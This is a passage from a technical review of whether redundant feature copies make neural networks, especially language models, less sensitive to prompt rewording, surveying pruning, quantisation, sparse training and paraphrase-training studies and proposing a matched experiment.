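| Wider layers | More copies, under some training conditions | Capacity, and how much features must overlap |
| Dropout | Encourages copies | Room for other features |
| Averaging over wordings | None inside the network | The input to each run, and the running cost |
| Pruning (removing weights) | Removes some copies | Accuracy and margins |
| Quantisation (rounding weights) | Keeps every copy | The precision of each copy |
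| Weight-sparse training | Discourages copies and shared neurons | Capability for a given size |
| Training on paraphrases | Unknown | Training data, loss or gradients |

### Wider layers and dropout

Doimo and colleagues ran the cleanest test of extra copies by varying the number of copies inside a single trained image classifier. They did not compare altered versions of the same image, so they measured accuracy rather than stability. Training a wider network from scratch is a less clean test, because width also gives features more room and may reduce interference.

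Dropout is an unreliable way to add redundancy, since it had almost no effect on redundancy in Nanda and colleagues' image models. An experimenter using dropout would therefore have to measure redundancy after training. Dropout also trains a network to cope with missing signals, which could make its behaviour more stable even if redundancy did not increase.

### Averaging over wordings and models

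Asking a question in several wordings and combining the answers can cancel errors that all the redundant copies inside a network share, because each wording produces partly different errors. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes Ask Me Anything, a method that turns each input into several question-and-answer prompts. The combined answers were better than those from a single hand-tuned prompt. A related method, self-consistency, combines several chains of reasoning from one prompt, so it averages over the random choice of tokens but not over different wordings.

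Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly under 70 per cent of wordings. Two wordings chosen at random give different answers 42 per cent of the time. If the experimenter takes a majority vote over five random wordings, two such votes differ only 27 per cent of the time, and each is right 84 per cent of the time. If the model is right under only 30 per cent of wordings, the votes agree just as often, but each is right only 16 per cent of the time. Majority voting therefore makes answers more consistent whether or not they are right. It also requires five runs of the model per answer, and the answers become sensitive to wording again once the voting stops.

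Averaging the outputs of separately trained models might also make behaviour more stable. Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another, so some errors due to format must differ between models. Models that learned from similar text probably share other errors, which averaging would not remove.

### What pruned classifiers lose

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning. For each image, they compared the most common label from the pruned networks with the most common label from the unpruned ones. Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.7 to 72.6 per cent, but it changed the most common label for 10.3 per cent of the images.

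The images affected by pruning were already hard to classify. An unpruned network classified about 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all images. People who examined a sample judged that 44 per cent of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9 per cent of the others. For many of these images, the network probably scored its top two classes almost equally before any pruning.

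Some of the changes would probably have occurred without compression. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost the same but changed the usual label for 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 that changed after Hooker and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the weights. Such slight rounding should change very few labels, so most of the 2,019 probably reflect differences between training runs. Pruning 90 per cent of the weights changed 5,136 labels, well above that level.

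Pruning also made the classifiers more sensitive to damaged images. Compared with the unpruned networks, networks pruned by 90 per cent were about 5 per cent less accurate on clean images, but 40 per cent less accurate on images with shot noise, a kind of random speckle. This fits the view that spare capacity protects a network, but not all pruning has this effect. *A Winning Hand* (2021) reports that compression can improve robustness on images unlike the training data.

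*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated Hooker and colleagues' comparison on text, using BERT and an older type of language network. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, removing half of BERT's weights with the pruning method that generally preserved accuracy best changed the usual answer for 5 per cent of the sentence pairs. Across the four datasets, the affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read.

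Tropeano and colleagues also found that pruning reduced accuracy much more on the affected texts than on the whole dataset. This is largely because they counted a text as affected only if its usual answer had changed. Neither study tested paraphrases. A question with a small margin should be vulnerable to both pruning and rewording, so the two may well affect many of the same questions.

### Pruned language models

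Larger language models can often lose more weights before their accuracy drops. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B kept nearly the same accuracy until 50 to 60 per cent of their weights were removed. On some tasks, the accuracy of OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B fell almost to chance soon after 20 per cent were removed. The paper attributes the difference to redundancy in the larger models.

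This seems to conflict with the Pythia experiments, in which larger models recovered less after damage to the heads that retrieve a name. But pruning generally removes the weights that appear least useful, while the Pythia experiments disabled some of the most useful heads. A model could have many expendable weights and still depend heavily on a few heads.

A model that solves a problem consistently can still have too little redundancy to stay consistent after pruning. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) examined 28 programming problems that a model had solved consistently before pruning. After 30 per cent pruning of the MLP layers, the model solved the 14 problems with shorter original responses 65 per cent of the time, and the other 14 only 30 per cent of the time. It could still solve each of those other 14 at least once in 512 attempts, but its answers varied much more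 from one attempt to the next.

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that pruned models perform well on tasks that do not involve generating text but often fail on those that do. Multiple-choice tests could miss this damage, so a study of pruning and prompt sensitivity should include longer answers.

### Features after quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple 7-bit scheme, the largest weight in a group sets the scale, and 63 equal steps lie between zero and that weight. If the largest weight is 0.63, each step is 0.01, so a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.24. Quantisation keeps every neuron, and therefore every copy, but adds a small error to each copy. Averaging should cancel some of these errors because rounding affects each weight separately.

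*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measures how this rounding affects the features of Google's Gemma-2-2B. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to compare each feature's activations before and after rounding, over the same 500,000 tokens. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation between the two is above 0.9, and as degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9.

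| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Degraded | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Lower perplexity is better, so the 7-bit model predicted text slightly better than the original, even though nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. The improvement appeared in all five text samples Duan checked. However, the original model's perplexity was 459 in this test and 46 in a second test with more context. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier had perplexities of about 10. The tests may not reflect how well Gemma normally works, so 7-bit rounding may not improve it in ordinary use.

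At 6 bits, 92 per cent of the quarter of features with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5 per cent of the quarter with the lowest. Pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount degraded mostly the same features. A prompt that activates the relevant features only weakly might therefore be especially vulnerable after compression, but Duan did not test the model's answers or reword any prompts.

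*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) offers a related hypothesis for why heavily quantised small models can still write rare words they can no longer define. A single feature, even if blurred, may be enough to produce a word, but defining it requires many features at once. If a definition needs ten features and each is independently readable 95 per cent of the time, all ten are readable together only about 60 per cent of the time.

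### Quantised models and reworded prompts

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, tested whether quantisation makes models more sensitive to wording. They gave programming tasks to 12 models before and after quantisation, then altered the requests by capitalising random letters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. In one case, translation changed "a given number of lists" to "a specified number of lists". The original DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a different, incorrect program in response, while the quantised version wrote the same correct program as before.

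Fang and colleagues conclude that quantised models are often more robust. The quantised version lost less accuracy in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.6 per cent) and the original in 54 (42.9 per cent), with no difference in the other 7. If each version were equally likely to do better, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Some of the comparisons use the same problems with stricter marking, so they are not independent. The study therefore gives little evidence of an overall effect in either direction. Quantisation helped smaller models more often, while models above 7 billion parameters tended to be steadier without it.

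In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues added random noise to the weights, and the quantised models generally withstood more of it. But they added noise only to parameters that can receive gradients, and weights stored as integers normally cannot, so the quantised models may have received less noise.

The measured effect of quantisation can depend on how the prompt is worded. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) used five wordings of the same task. For SmolLM2 1.7B, one form of 8-bit quantisation reduced the share of biased answers under every wording, but the reduction ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. The quantised model also wrongly declined to answer more often, by 4 to 32 points depending on the wording.

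### Models with few connections

Gradient descent normally leaves duplicates in place, but training can discourage them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. With so few connections, a network cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

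Sparse and dense models were tested on 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. However, making a model of fixed size sparser reduced its capability, and a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability.

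Gao and colleagues found that lengthening a list, which should be irrelevant, could change how a model closed its brackets, though they do not report a test with reworded prompts. One circuit determines whether the list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head responds to whether the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. When a nested list was long enough, the model wrongly closed only one bracket.

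Dense models of similar ability made the same error, so neither the sparse model's low redundancy nor the dense models' higher redundancy prevented this instability. The cause seems to be the counting method, which all copies would share, however many there were.

Sparse training did not eliminate redundancy either. In the same circuit, part of one attention layer mostly repeated and amplified a signal from the previous layer. Gao and colleagues could replace that part with a rescaled version of the earlier signal with little loss in performance.

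### Training on several wordings

Training a model on several wordings of each question is meant to reduce prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compares several ways of doing this in four models. The simplest adds paraphrases to the training data. Another penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between wordings, and a third penalises differences between its internal representations of those wordings. These methods improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce variation on individual questions. The benefits of the two penalties did not carry over from the training data to the test data.

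Different wordings can push the same weight in opposite directions. This happened for 57 per cent of the weights being trained, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The thesis proposes averaging only the gradients with the majority sign. If three wordings give gradients of 3, 2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.3, but the majority average is 2.5. When all of a model's weights were trainable, methods of this kind nearly halved the variance on individual questions with little loss of accuracy.

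The conflicting gradients might mean that different wordings use different routes, but they could also arise if one shared route needed different corrections for each wording. The improvement could also have several explanations, since training could have merged separate routes, added copies or only increased the margins. On average, 54 per cent of the variation came from how particular wordings combined with particular questions, so choosing one good wording for every question would not remove that part.

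*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes a method that needs no extra paraphrases. It finds a disturbance of the model's internal state that imitates a harmful paraphrase, then trains the model to answer correctly despite that disturbance. This improved average performance across paraphrases. The method is similar to adversarial training, which increased the number of features in some image classifiers and reduced it in others, so we cannot assume that this method increases redundancy or that it reduces it.

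### A claimed theorem

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, claim to have proved that redundancy implies robustness. Their paper does not include the theorem, its assumptions or a proof, so readers cannot check the claim. Their informal argument is that networks learn several detectors for the same concept and can use another when a disturbance disables one.

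A theorem of this kind would need an assumption about how often the detectors fail together. Suppose a network has three detectors, any one of which is enough, and each fails on 10 per cent of rewordings. If the failures are independent, all three fail on one rewording in 1,000. If half of each detector's failures have a cause common to all three, all three fail on about 5 per cent of rewordings, 50 times as often. Adding detectors cannot reduce this below 5 per cent. Correlated failures would therefore break any general guarantee, and Buono and colleagues do not discuss them.

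The proposed measure of redundancy also cannot show that internal change causes stable output. It increases when a network changes a great deal internally but keeps the same output, so it takes the stability as given. The network might only have changed in ways that do not affect its output.

Some kinds of redundancy have no effect on stability. *The Role of Redundancy in the Robustness of Random Boolean Networks* studied networks of simple on-off units, each with a table that determines how it responds to its inputs. Some inputs were redundant, meaning that they made no difference to the unit's response. Reducing the number of these inputs did not change how the network responded to a different starting state or to small changes in the tables. The paper treats duplicate units as a separate case.

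### Matched models and the same paraphrases

None of these experiments measures both how redundant a model is and how many of its answers change when prompts are reworded. A test that did both would need closely matched models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes a possible starting point, the same eight-layer transformer trained at five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90 per cent zeros, with three random starts. These models predict steps in computer-checked proofs, so rewording a prompt might mean renaming its variables. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a sparse model and a dense one, both trained on simple stories. These could be tested with ordinary paraphrases, but with only one pair, a difference could be due to chance in training.

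Because sparsity does not directly measure redundancy, the researchers would first need to find out how many neurons each model can lose at random, and whether it can still do a task after they disable one of its routes. They would then give every model the same paraphrases and compare questions with similar margins. They would also need to take the earlier precautions against rounding noise and rigid scoring.

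Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If 10 per cent of answers flip in one model and 8 per cent in another, the researchers would need about 3,200 questions per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also need several training runs at each level of redundancy, since two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

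A smaller experiment could use a single network with known copies of a feature. The researchers would keep one, two, four or eight copies, rescale their output so the typical margin stayed the same, and repeat the paraphrase test. As a control, they would add independent noise to each copy instead of rewording the prompt. If extra copies prevented flips from noise but not from rewording, the copies would be working as expected but would share the errors that rewording causes.
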